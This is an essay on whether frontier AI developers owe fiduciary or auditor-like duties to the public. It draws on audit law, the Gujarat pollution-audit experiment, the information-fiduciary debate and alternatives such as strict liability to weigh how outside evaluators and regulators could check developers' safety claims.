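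The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, Amodei's first essay was a proposal to slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström revised the proposed speed to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop. If he is right about the danger, the ordinary duty not to harm already forbids what Anthropic is doing, and a 90-day wait would not be enough either.

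Others doubt that outsiders can tell what has changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, in a document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It released two new models on 9 November and joined the stock exchange ten days later. None of this shows that the delay was insincere, and Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account to judge whether the postponement made the next model safer.

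### If only the careful company stops

Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Developers often argue more broadly that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will take its place and the public will be worse off. A trustee should care about that outcome too, since her duty is to protect the beneficiaries, and she does not protect them just by avoiding wrongdoing herself.

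A careless rival alone doesn't make stopping the worse choice, though. Suppose the careful company's next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 2% chance. If both go ahead, the total risk is about 3%. If the careful company stops, its 1% disappears, but the rival's risk may rise because nobody is setting it a good example or building defences against its model. Stopping is worse only if the rival's risk rises above 3%. If it rises to 2.5%, stopping still makes the public safer.

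Amodei claims that Anthropic reduces the risk from its rivals. He says its safety methods spread to other companies, partly because job candidates tell those companies they chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. He also argues that safely built AI will help people defend themselves against AI that others build carelessly. These effects may be real, but nobody has measured whether they exceed the risk that Anthropic adds. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Every developer profits from believing that it is the careful one, so a developer judging whether it reduces risk overall has the same conflict of interest as one rating its own model.

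The size of the lead matters too. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail American ones by 6 to 12 months. An 11-day pause or a six-week delay therefore does not give competitors the lead, though stopping alone for two years might. The argument is also weak against the less demanding duties, because a company can look for dangers and warn hospitals about them while competing as hard as ever.

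Even when the argument succeeds, it may be a better case for coordination than for going ahead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether other developers follow comparable standards. If developers are reluctant to stop alone because they don't know what others are doing, a developer that takes the argument seriously should help others check its own practices.

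### A trustee nobody appointed

The main objection to a duty to act is that it would give developers too much power. If a company only has to disclose the network test, hospitals, legislators and voters can decide what to do about it. If the company also has to protect the public, its managers must decide how much danger other people should accept and how long they should wait for the benefits. Nobody outside the company chose those managers, and a broader duty to the public may make them feel more entitled to decide on its behalf.

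Delay can also do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, a needless year's delay would lead to the deaths of many patients who had no say in it. The duty to investigate can also increase a company's power because, as Lange notes, a developer that wants to detect harm its users cannot see must watch them more closely.

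But developers already have most of this power. A company with a dangerous model has to release it or hold it back, and it decides for other people either way. A duty of loyalty at least rules out some reasons for the decision, such as the company's profits. The objection is much stronger against a company that treats the duty as a licence, for example by telling legislators they need not regulate it because it already acts as humanity's trustee.

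A defender of trusteeship can also reply that power held in trust is accountable by definition, since the beneficiary can ask a court to overrule or remove the trustee. For AI developers, this reply works only if somebody takes the place of the beneficiary and the court.

Outside evaluators can do part of the job. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreement but says developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even an evaluator with full access can't order a company to stop. OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release, but most developers have no similar body above them.

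The two companies' November proposals would put different people in charge. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The developers would resemble trustees who promise to supervise one another. Amodei, who wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," proposes that public agencies or licensed outside bodies test models. Regulators could then block a model's release or even its training.

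Amodei's plan is the better answer to the objection, because it would give someone else the power to overrule the developer. But it depends on governments that have shown little interest in slowing down. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese response was hostile too. The accord six companies signed at the White House later that month is voluntary.

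Until a public body can overrule them, developers have reason to prefer actions that others can still reverse. If a company postpones a launch by six weeks and gives the evidence to a government, officials can tell it that it was too cautious. But nobody can recall the copies once a company publishes the weights of a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

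## Can the auditor's duty to the public serve as a model?

A company that sells shares to the American public must let outside accountants examine its books. The company pays these auditors, which gives them a conflict of interest, but investors who pay them nothing rely on them to say whether the accounts are right. If auditors have a duty to those investors, an AI developer's outside examiners might have a similar duty to the public, even if the developer pays them. The public would then have someone who could see the network test and whose job was not to sell the model.

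### A public watchdog

In 1975 the US tax authority, the IRS, began a routine check of the oil company Amerada Hess. It found $7,830 of questionable payments from a "special disbursement account" and opened a criminal investigation. It demanded the files of Amerada's auditor, Arthur Young & Co. In some of these files, the auditor had estimated how much more tax Amerada might have to pay if the IRS challenged its returns. Those estimates would show the IRS where the returns were weakest. Amerada told Arthur Young not to hand anything over.

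An appeal court protected the auditor's tax estimates from the IRS because it feared that companies would otherwise stop confiding in their auditors. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection in United States v. Arthur Young & Co. (1984). Chief Justice Burger wrote that a lawyer, as the client's confidential adviser, presents the client's case in the best possible light, while an auditor who certifies a company's public reports owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. He called this a "public watchdog" function that demands "total independence from the client at all times".

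Burger also answered the appeal court's fear. An auditor may not simply take the managers' word. If they restrict its examination, it must replace a clean report with a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except in some respect), an adverse opinion (they are not fair) or a disclaimer (it cannot tell). Any of these warns investors, and he thought responsible managers would not risk one to hide a doubtful tax position.

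An AI developer could likewise object that its staff will write less frankly if outsiders read their records. Burger's answer works for AI only if a bad report would hurt the developer. Investors may sell their shares in a company that cannot get a clean audit. But if an examiner announces that a developer refused to show it the training logs, the developer may lose very little unless customers or a regulator insist on a clean report.

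The case also suggests how an examiner could handle dangerous details. Investors see the auditor's opinion but not the working papers behind it, which the state can demand when it needs them. An examiner of the network-breaking model could likewise publish a verdict and show only officials how the break-ins work.

### Who can sue a careless auditor?

Burger was deciding what the tax authority could see, not whether an investor could sue. More than fifty years earlier, in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) had written the opinion of New York's highest court on what auditors owe a stranger who loses money by relying on them.

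Fred Stern Co. imported rubber with borrowed money. Its accountants, Touche, Niven & Co., supplied 32 certified copies of its balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. A Stern employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger, in his own handwriting, just below the total that a junior accountant had entered. The 17 invoices behind the new figure had no shipping numbers, so a glance at them would have raised suspicion. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one of the copies when it lent Stern money, and lost much of that money when Stern went bankrupt.

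A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for the accountants' carelessness. Cardozo agreed that the evidence showed carelessness, but his court threw out the award. If accountants had to pay everyone who relied on a careless mistake, he wrote, they would be liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the accountants with public weighers in an earlier case, who had misstated the weight of a shipment of beans. The weighers were liable to the buyer because they had written their certificate for the buyer's use.

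Cardozo treated the fraud claim differently. The accountants owed everyone who might see the balance sheet a duty not to deceive them, and he counted pretending to know something as fraud. The accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, but a jury might find that they had never looked at the invoices, so he ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

*Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (House of Lords, 1990) concerned the legally required audit of Fidelity, a British maker of electrical equipment. Fidelity's shares fell from 143p to 63p in three months in 1984. Caparo began buying them, continued after the audited accounts came out, and by October owned almost the whole company. Caparo then claimed that the £1.3 million profit in the accounts should have been a loss of more than £400,000, and that the auditors had been careless.

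The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care when it bought shares, even though it was already a shareholder when it made the later purchases. Someone who makes a careless statement is liable for another person's financial loss only if he gave the statement to a known recipient, for a specific purpose he knew about, and the recipient relied on it. Parliament had required audits so that shareholders as a body could exercise their rights at the company's general meetings, not to help anyone choose investments.

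An auditor can therefore have a public role without owing compensation to every member of the public harmed by a mistake. This arrangement might suit AI examiners. Suppose one carelessly approves the network-breaking model and criminals use it against 1,000 hospitals. If every hospital and patient could sue the examiner, few organisations would take on such work. A regulator could fine or disqualify a careless examiner instead. The Supreme Court of Canada required a defined class of beneficiaries to find a fiduciary duty, but an examiner can have a public role without such a class.

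Developers can take less comfort from these rulings, which concern people who lost money by relying on what someone else had written. Cardozo distinguished words from physical dangers. He noted that a careless manufacturer can be liable to people injured using its product, even if they did not buy it from the manufacturer, and that anyone who launches an obviously dangerous thing must keep it within bounds. A court might have to decide whether an AI model is more like a physical product, such as a car, or a written statement, such as an auditor's certificate. But when a patient dies because an attack has shut down his hospital, the harm is not only financial, and he need not have relied on anything the developer wrote.

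Cardozo and Burger also disagreed about how public an accountant's role is. Cardozo thought accountants were public only in the sense that anyone could hire them, and that any "change so revolutionary" as making them liable to strangers for carelessness should come from legislation. By Burger's time, federal law required companies with publicly traded shares to publish audited accounts, which gave auditors a public role even though legislation had not given every investor a right to sue. AI examiners who work at a developer's invitation are closer to the accountants Cardozo described in 1931.

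### Going over the managers' heads

American law also tells auditors what to do when a company won't correct a serious problem. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, appears in the U.S. Code. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act must follow these steps:

1. It decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how this would affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, it informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
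2. It reports directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken proper action, and the failure would probably justify a departure from its standard report or its resignation.
3. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns must still send the report.

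An auditor that has reached the second step can't avoid sending its report by resigning. The SEC can fine it for wilfully failing to send the report, and investors can't sue it for what the report says.

A similar rule could be useful in AI. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert, an outside examiner with a duty like the one in section 10A might have had to make sure more senior people knew. But section 10A applies only to illegal acts, and a developer doesn't break the law just by having a dangerous test result. A version for AI would need another trigger, such as evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold or that a safeguard doesn't work.

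Section 10A also contains rules to protect auditors' independence. Directors who are independent of management must choose the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The auditor may not keep the company's books or sell it several other services, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years in a row. Still, those directors sit on the company's own board, and the company pays the auditor.

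### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when that changes. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to commission a yearly audit. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and the air, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator.

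The plants chose and paid their auditors. Some rules were meant to prevent collusion. For instance, an audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. This was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

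The researchers and the regulator randomly moved about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
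| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of those plants to check how honest the ordinary audits were. They had not told the auditors that they might do this. The ordinary auditors had reported many readings just below the limit when the true figure was above it. Such readings were probably less likely to attract attention than a violation.

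Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' work under the two systems, so it was not due only to more honest firms joining the new one. The same firm could misreport readings for a plant that had hired it and report more accurately on a plant that had not.

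A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system were also polluting less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It could order them to close or have their electricity disconnected, so they had good reason to care about an accurate report.

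Because the researchers changed several things at once, they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and checks are weak if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win clients. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. Most of the plants were textile factories, which differ from AI companies in many ways.

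One of those differences affects how many checks are needed. Suppose that an auditor invents *n* readings and that each has an independent 20% chance of being checked. The chance that the colleges check at least one of them is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

A regulator that rechecks a random 20% of a pollution auditor's readings has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten invented readings, but only a 20% chance of catching a single invented one. A pollution auditor takes many readings, while an AI examiner's verdict may depend on a few large tests. A regulator would therefore have to repeat a much larger share of those tests to deter a dishonest examiner equally well.

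### Who examines AI developers?

AI developers still usually choose their outside examiners, as in Gujarat's ordinary system. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Their inquiry began with the events of 7 July, so it did not cover the alert that staff had dismissed on 27 June.

The two organisations published their own findings in August, and in October they reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. So an examiner chosen by a developer can still publish unwelcome findings. But the developer can choose someone else next time, which gives it some influence even over an examiner that takes no money from it. The two organisations also had not verified OpenAI's repairs, whereas in Gujarat someone other than the auditor remeasured a sample of the plants.

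Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access like their employees have, though according to thezvi they have not yet fully provided it. With that access, evaluators could come across a test they would never have known to ask about, which is a great advantage over having to request each document.

Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may also begin to think like them. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors psychologically cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in their clients' interests. In their own study, though, better incentives improved the work even of firms used to pleasing the plants they audited. A five-year limit like section 10A's would help, but Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms had not kept the ordinary audits honest.

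The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, and legislators have taken up AI auditing in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 and SB 813. Gujarat's experience suggests that requiring an audit is not enough. The state had required audits for more than a decade before the experiment, yet nearly a third of the readings in the ordinary system were still falsely reported as within the limit. Even an accurate audit may change little if no regulator can act on it, since Gujarat's plants cleaned up under the threat of penalties.

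A regulator could copy the new system by keeping a list of qualified examiners, charging developers a fixed fee and assigning an examiner to each model at random. Developers would object that an unreleased model could go to people they do not trust, so the regulator would have to vet examiners for security as well as skill. Candidates are also scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations have examined frontier developers from the inside. With only three or four examiners, each would soon know every developer well, so random assignment would matter less.

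Paying for accuracy would be harder still. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney in the same week should get similar results, but two honest teams that try to make a model break into a network may not, because one may think of a better attack. If the regulator cut the first team's pay whenever the second found something new, it might punish bad luck or lesser skill rather than dishonesty. It could instead check whether the first team ran the tests it said it ran, and reward examiners who find real weaknesses.

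### Whom the model binds

Arthur Young chose to be an auditor and certified someone else's statements. A frontier developer has done neither, and corresponds instead to Amerada, the company Arthur Young audited. Burger did not say that Amerada owed its ultimate allegiance to the public. The auditing model therefore places the duty of independent service on METR, Redwood and other outside examiners, not on developers.

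Under the model, developers would still have to publish true statements, open their records to a competent examiner and not punish the examiner for what it finds. But these are the duties of an honest business under inspection. A company can fulfil them while trying to earn as much as it can, which a trustee could not do.

Developers complicate this division of labour when they rate their own models. When a developer declares in a system card that a model's safeguards are adequate, it is partly reporting on itself and partly giving the kind of verdict an auditor gives. If it invites the public to rely on that verdict, it has chosen to take on part of the auditor's role, and Cardozo's rule on fraud is then a reasonable minimum standard. A developer that certifies safeguards it hasn't tested is claiming knowledge it doesn't have, and this wrongs anyone it invites to rely on the statement, however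 large and ill-defined that group is.

Even an auditor's duty is not quite a trustee's, because an auditor manages nothing on investors' behalf and doesn't take their side. Investors about to sell would like flattering accounts and those about to buy would like gloomy ones, but the auditor gives both the same report. This duty is therefore easier to owe to everyone than a duty of loyalty. An examiner who finds a 14% chance that a model is dangerous has to make sure that figure is right and report it to someone who can use it, but doesn't have to decide how to weigh present users against people born in 2060.

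For the same reason, an examiner cannot replace whoever decides about the release. Arthur Young could refuse to certify Amerada's accounts, but it could not run the company. Someone still has to decide whether a 14% chance is too high, and the developer makes that decision unless the law gives it to a public body.

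## Is the fiduciary idea the wrong one for AI developers?

American legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether companies such as Facebook and Google are fiduciaries of the people whose data they collect. Critics attack the fiduciary idea itself, so most of their objections also apply to the claim that AI developers hold knowledge of AI risk in trust for the public.

### Users, shareholders and the public

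Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the proposal in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) as a way to protect privacy without violating the constitutional right to free speech. An *information fiduciary* is a person or business that has special duties about information because of its relationship with the people it got the information from. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. For example, a dating site could suggest partners based on what its members write, but it could not sell a lender the names of members who mention losing their jobs.

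Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that a company like Facebook could act as a fiduciary for its users. Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. Addictive use and divisive posts, for instance, harm users but bring in advertising money. Khan and Pozen thought directors would have to break their duty to shareholders to serve users, unless the duty to users gave way whenever it seriously threatened profits. They argued that a duty limited in this way would hardly be fiduciary at all.

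Balkin replied that his model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders, although it would change how the companies do business. Andrew Tuch explains why in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). Under Balkin's proposal the company owes duties to users, while under Delaware law its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Delaware law also forbids directors from having the company break the law for profit. So if a statute required Facebook to be loyal to its users, the directors would have to make sure it complied, just as they must make sure it pays its taxes.

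Tuch points out that the investment bank Goldman Sachs manages more than a trillion dollars for customers to whom it owes fiduciary duties, while its directors owe duties to its shareholders. When the retailer eToys claimed that Goldman had been its fiduciary in a share sale, Goldman could have argued that its directors' duties came first, but neither its briefs nor the court's decision mentioned those duties.

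This is a good answer for duties that the law imposes on a company, but no law yet makes AI developers fiduciaries of the public. If the duty is only moral, the directors of an ordinary company cannot cite it as a legal limit on their pursuit of profit. They still have a lot of freedom, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions that directors make honestly and on adequate information. Henry Ford did lose to his shareholders in Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), but he had said that his company had made too much money and should share it with the public. Directors who postpone the network-breaking model need only believe, quite plausibly, that an attack on hospitals would also hurt the company.

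Divided loyalty is a more serious problem if a developer is a fiduciary of both its users and the public. Tuch notes that duties typically conflict when a fiduciary owes them to people with competing interests. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant in confidence that he has found a way around its safeguards and plans to attack a hospital. The developer would owe the user confidentiality and would owe the hospital a warning. A law could put the warning first, as it can for doctors, as long as developers told users beforehand.

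Khan and Pozen also object to Balkin's comparison of digital companies with doctors and lawyers. In their introduction to a symposium on the paper, they write that Facebook provides a communications network, not expert judgment on each user's behalf. They add that a beneficiary traditionally understands and approves the main terms of the relationship. Surveys suggest, however, that over two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it collects data to classify their interests. The public has agreed to even less of what AI developers do.

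According to Tuch, Claudia Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees* (2020) suggests that digital companies are in many respects more like trustees than professionals. This helps with the problem of approval, since a trustee can hold a house for a baby who understands nothing about it. But a trustee needs something to hold. LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* finds fiduciary principles a good fit for the data that platforms collect, partly because the law has long applied them to people entrusted with something valuable. The public has not entrusted AI developers with the results of their own tests, so Haupt's comparison suits Facebook better than it suits them.

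The conflict with shareholders is therefore a reason to write the duty into law rather than abandon it. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* similarly argued that Balkin's proposal was valuable mainly as a framework for legislation, and reported that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary.

### Would the label get in the way of regulation?

A company that calls itself a fiduciary sounds as if it already has strict obligations, so legislators may see less need to impose any. Khan and Pozen feared that Balkin's idea would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of digital companies. They thought the harm came mainly from Facebook's business model and market dominance, and that a duty of loyalty might leave both unchanged.

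The fiduciary idea has appealed to people it was meant to restrain. According to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared to endorse it in an interview. His approval is weak evidence that he thought the duties would be easy to satisfy, because he may instead have preferred one clear national rule to many unclear ones.

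Better evidence would come from the laws themselves. If bills that call developers fiduciaries also exempt them from inspections or override stricter state laws, the label is helping to displace regulation. Researchers could also tell some legislators that a developer has declared a fiduciary duty to humanity, and tell others only what the company makes. If the first group showed less support for independent testing, Khan and Pozen's fear would be well founded. Comparing places that use fiduciary language with places that don't would be less useful. Haupt observes that the fiduciary idea spreads where public law is absent or has failed, so weak regulation may cause the fiduciary talk rather than result from it.

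The history of Balkin's proposal cannot settle the question, because legislators never tested it. William Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), writes that it shaped academic debate but "never took hold in law". Balkin proposed it alongside other reforms. In his 2020 essay, he treated online companies' legal immunity for what their users post as a subsidy. He argued that the government should grant it only to companies that accept fiduciary duties, let other companies' applications work with theirs, and open their algorithms to government inspectors.

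His bargain suggests a safeguard for AI. If a developer declares its loyalty to the public, legislators could treat that as a reason to inspect the company, since a company that really puts the public first has little reason to refuse. They should be suspicious of a developer that offers the declaration in place of inspection.

Developers who call themselves trustees may become complacent. This is a strong objection to letting them claim the title, but it doesn't show that they have no fiduciary duty. A doctor who becomes smug about his duty to his patients still owes it to them.

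### What would a fiduciary duty add?

Someone could accept that developers have serious obligations and still think the word "fiduciary" adds nothing. Negligence law makes people pay for harm their carelessness causes. Manufacturers sometimes have to warn people about dangerous products, and statutes such as California's SB 53 require developers to report certain incidents and assessments. A fiduciary duty would be worth adding only if it required something these laws do not.

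A fiduciary duty might require disclosure before anyone gets hurt. In a negligence case, the hospital can normally claim damages only after it has suffered harm, and it must then show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. That would be difficult if the hospital had never heard of the network test. The prospect of being sued gives developers a reason to warn people, but a much weaker one if they expect nobody to trace an attack to their model.

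A reporting statute with a fixed deadline can fill most of this gap, but legislators can only list the dangers they have thought of. Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob, in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), describe fiduciary duties as "robust", meaning that a fiduciary must look out for new information about the beneficiary's interests and change course in response. Suppose the developer's staff discover that hospital software sometimes gives wrong doses when it reads text written by the new model. A fiduciary would have to report this even if no statute mentioned such a danger. A legislature could get much the same result by adding a clause that covers any other serious danger.

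The fiduciary idea more clearly adds rules against conflicts of interest. Negligence law asks whether someone behaved with reasonable care, so a driver who is late for work isn't negligent if she drives carefully. Fiduciary law also restricts who may make a decision and what they may consider in making it. A loyal trustee would therefore have to delay the launch when 1,000 hospitals are at risk, even though ordinary care, on the simplest account, would allow it. Legislators can copy some of these rules, as they have to keep auditors independent. But they would need a reason to stop a company from weighing its own profits as companies ordinarily do, and a duty of loyalty is one such reason.

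The remaining candidate is the surrender of gains. A disloyal trustee must give up his profit even if he has done no damage, whereas a careless driver pays only for the damage she does. This remedy seems well suited to a developer that hides a test result but happens to cause no harm.

As a deterrent, though, it works only if the developer expects to be found out. Suppose concealing the test is worth $200 million and there is a one in four chance that anyone will discover it. If the company has to surrender its gain when that happens, it still expects to keep

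(1 − 0.25) × $200 million = $150 million.

To remove the temptation, the penalty would have to be at least $200 million ÷ 0.25 = $800 million. A trustee who surrenders his profit loses only what he gained, but a legislature can set a larger fine. Tuch similarly suggests making violations easier to detect or raising the penalties if directors who own shares are tempted to let their company neglect its duties to users. So fines and inspections would probably remove the temptation better than fiduciary law.

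A well-written statute could therefore supply most of what a fiduciary duty would add. This weakens the legal claim more than the moral one. Where no such statute exists, a developer still has to decide what to do with its results, and the lack of a legal requirement is a poor excuse for keeping quiet about a danger to hospitals.

### Loyalty stretched to everyone

Leib and Galoob give a more philosophical reason for doubt. They argue that fiduciary duties, unlike most legal duties, govern how people think as well as what they do. A fiduciary must give weight to the beneficiary's interests for their own sake and act for the right reasons. They conclude that fiduciary theory fits only areas of public life where officials' reasoning matters in this way.

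They think it explains some features of judging well. A judge who decides a case by tossing a coin has failed in her job even if she reaches the right result. They doubt it works for international law, where what counts is how states behave. A country that scraps its missiles to save money has still fully complied with a disarmament treaty.

Most of AI safety looks more like the treaty. If a developer's safeguards keep criminals out of hospital networks, patients have no reason to care whether the company built them out of kindness or fear of lawsuits. But deciding what to do about a 14% chance of danger is more like judging. Reasonable people can disagree about the answer, and outsiders may never learn whether it was right, so the public has to care whether the managers reached it by weighing the danger or by looking at the launch date. Leib and Galoob's argument is compatible with a fiduciary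 duty in such decisions, but not with a general fiduciary theory of what developers owe the public.

Criddle and Fox-Decent dispute this account of fiduciary duty. They judge a state by whether its actions can be interpreted as taken on everyone's behalf. If they are right, the fiduciary idea applies more widely but requires less of those it covers. A developer could satisfy their test by giving a good public justification for a release it had decided on for profit.

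In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), the legal scholar Seth Davis examined what happened when American courts and legislators treated public officials as fiduciaries. He thinks the comparison fails because officials do not serve a distinct group with a clear common goal. In his view, the comparison either restates old political problems in new words or produces rules that officials cannot work with.

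One of his examples is a federal law against depriving people of "honest services". Prosecutors first used it mainly against officials who had enriched themselves, but in the 1970s they began to stretch it. In United States v. Mandel, an appeal court held that a governor of Maryland could be guilty for promoting legislation that benefited his friends in the racetrack business, even though prosecutors had not shown that he had a direct interest in it. Critics objected that political favours were an old and well-known part of American life, and that nobody could tell where the crime began. In Skilling v. United States (2010), the Supreme Court limited the law to bribes and kickbacks.

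The federal government's relationship with Native American tribes is an even closer parallel, because it led to a dispute about access to information. The government manages some property in trust for tribes. An ordinary trustee usually has to show beneficiaries the legal advice it received about running the trust. The Jicarilla Apache Nation asked to see such advice when it alleged that the government had mismanaged its funds. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to follow the ordinary rule, partly because it represents many competing public interests. A developer that claimed to be everyone's trustee could refuse to show its records to the threatened hospital on the same grounds, because the more people it served, the more easily it could find some whose interests justified secrecy.

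Davis's examples also show which fiduciary duties still work when extended to new settings. He finds a narrow criminal ban on officials' self-dealing "largely unobjectionable", though he notes that one can defend it without fiduciary theory, for instance because corruption gives some citizens unequal access to politicians. The ban on bribes and kickbacks outlasted the broader duty because people largely agree on what a bribe is. Likewise, a rule barring anyone with a bonus tied to the launch from rating the network test is clear enough to enforce, while a rule that managers must always do what is best for humanity is not.

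A developer could make its loyalty more definite by adopting the single purpose of protecting people from its own models, but this would not make the public its client. Even Marks, who thinks courts can already treat some companies that deploy AI as fiduciaries, ties their duties to what a particular product has led its user to expect. He does not think a company owes these duties to all its users, let alone to people who have never used its products.

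Dilution is therefore a convincing objection to a broad duty of loyalty towards everyone, but not to specific rules about conflicts of interest.

### Other ways to do the same work

If much of the fiduciary idea can be replaced, the main candidates are professional ethics, the kind of regulation that governs public utilities, and strict liability.

Professional ethics would place duties on the people who run the tests. An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe can refuse to approve it, and her profession may support her if her employer objects. This approach partly suits AI developers, since their staff have expertise that the public cannot check. But people can work on frontier models without belonging to any profession that could discipline or defend them. Even a strong profession would not control the release, because managers could hear an engineer's warning and release the model anyway.

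A public utility, such as an electricity company, provides something that people can hardly do without and often have no choice about. Regulators therefore control its prices, inspect its equipment and require it to serve everyone. Treating AI developers as utilities would reflect the fact that people cannot avoid the consequences of developers' decisions, and would allow a public body to overrule those decisions. But the duty to serve everyone fits AI badly, because the public needs some models to be kept from some people.

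Regulators could also borrow Khan's proposal to separate parts of large technology companies. Congress did something similar in the 1930s, when it made banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. If the company that built a model could not also certify it, the network test would no longer be assigned to people with an interest in launching the model. The drawback is that the certifiers would need deep access to a model they had not built.

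Under *strict liability*, a developer would pay for the harm its models cause even if it had been careful. This rule is apt because the developer created the danger and profits from it. Courts would not have to examine anyone's motives, and a patient harmed by a model could claim compensation as easily as a customer could, even if the patient had never heard of the developer.

Strict liability would still permit some decisions that loyalty forbids. If 1,000 hospitals face a total expected loss of $70 million and a delay would cost the company $200 million, the company does better to release the model and pay for the damage. Strict liability also works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose only a tenth of that amount. And since victims need evidence to connect their losses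 to a model, strict liability might make the company even more reluctant to share its records.

The table shows how far each approach responds to the features of the developer's position that make people want to call it a trustee.

| Feature of the developer's position | Fiduciary duty | Professional ethics | Utility-style regulation | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows things that outsiders cannot check | Yes, through candour | Partly, if staff speak up | Yes, through inspection | No |
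| It profits from a reassuring judgment | Yes, by keeping profit out of the decision | Partly, through individual conscience | Partly, unless certification is separate | Partly, by making mistakes expensive |
| It decides alone how much danger others face | Partly, by limiting its reasons | No | Yes, because a regulator can overrule it | No |
| It created the danger | No, since a trustee owes as much for dangers he did not cause | No | Partly, through safety rules | Yes |
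| People cannot avoid the consequences | Disputed, since they have entrusted nothing to it | Partly, if the code puts public safety first | Yes | Yes, through compensation |

A legislature could combine these approaches, and utility-style regulation is the most comprehensive on its own. But even a good regulator would depend on the developer's staff to recognise and report unexpected dangers, and to interpret ambiguous results honestly before an inspector sees them. Strict liability gives staff little reason to do so if they expect nobody to trace the harm. A conscientious engineer might speak up anyway, but she would be in a stronger position if her managers were also forbidden to weigh the benefits of launching against her warning.
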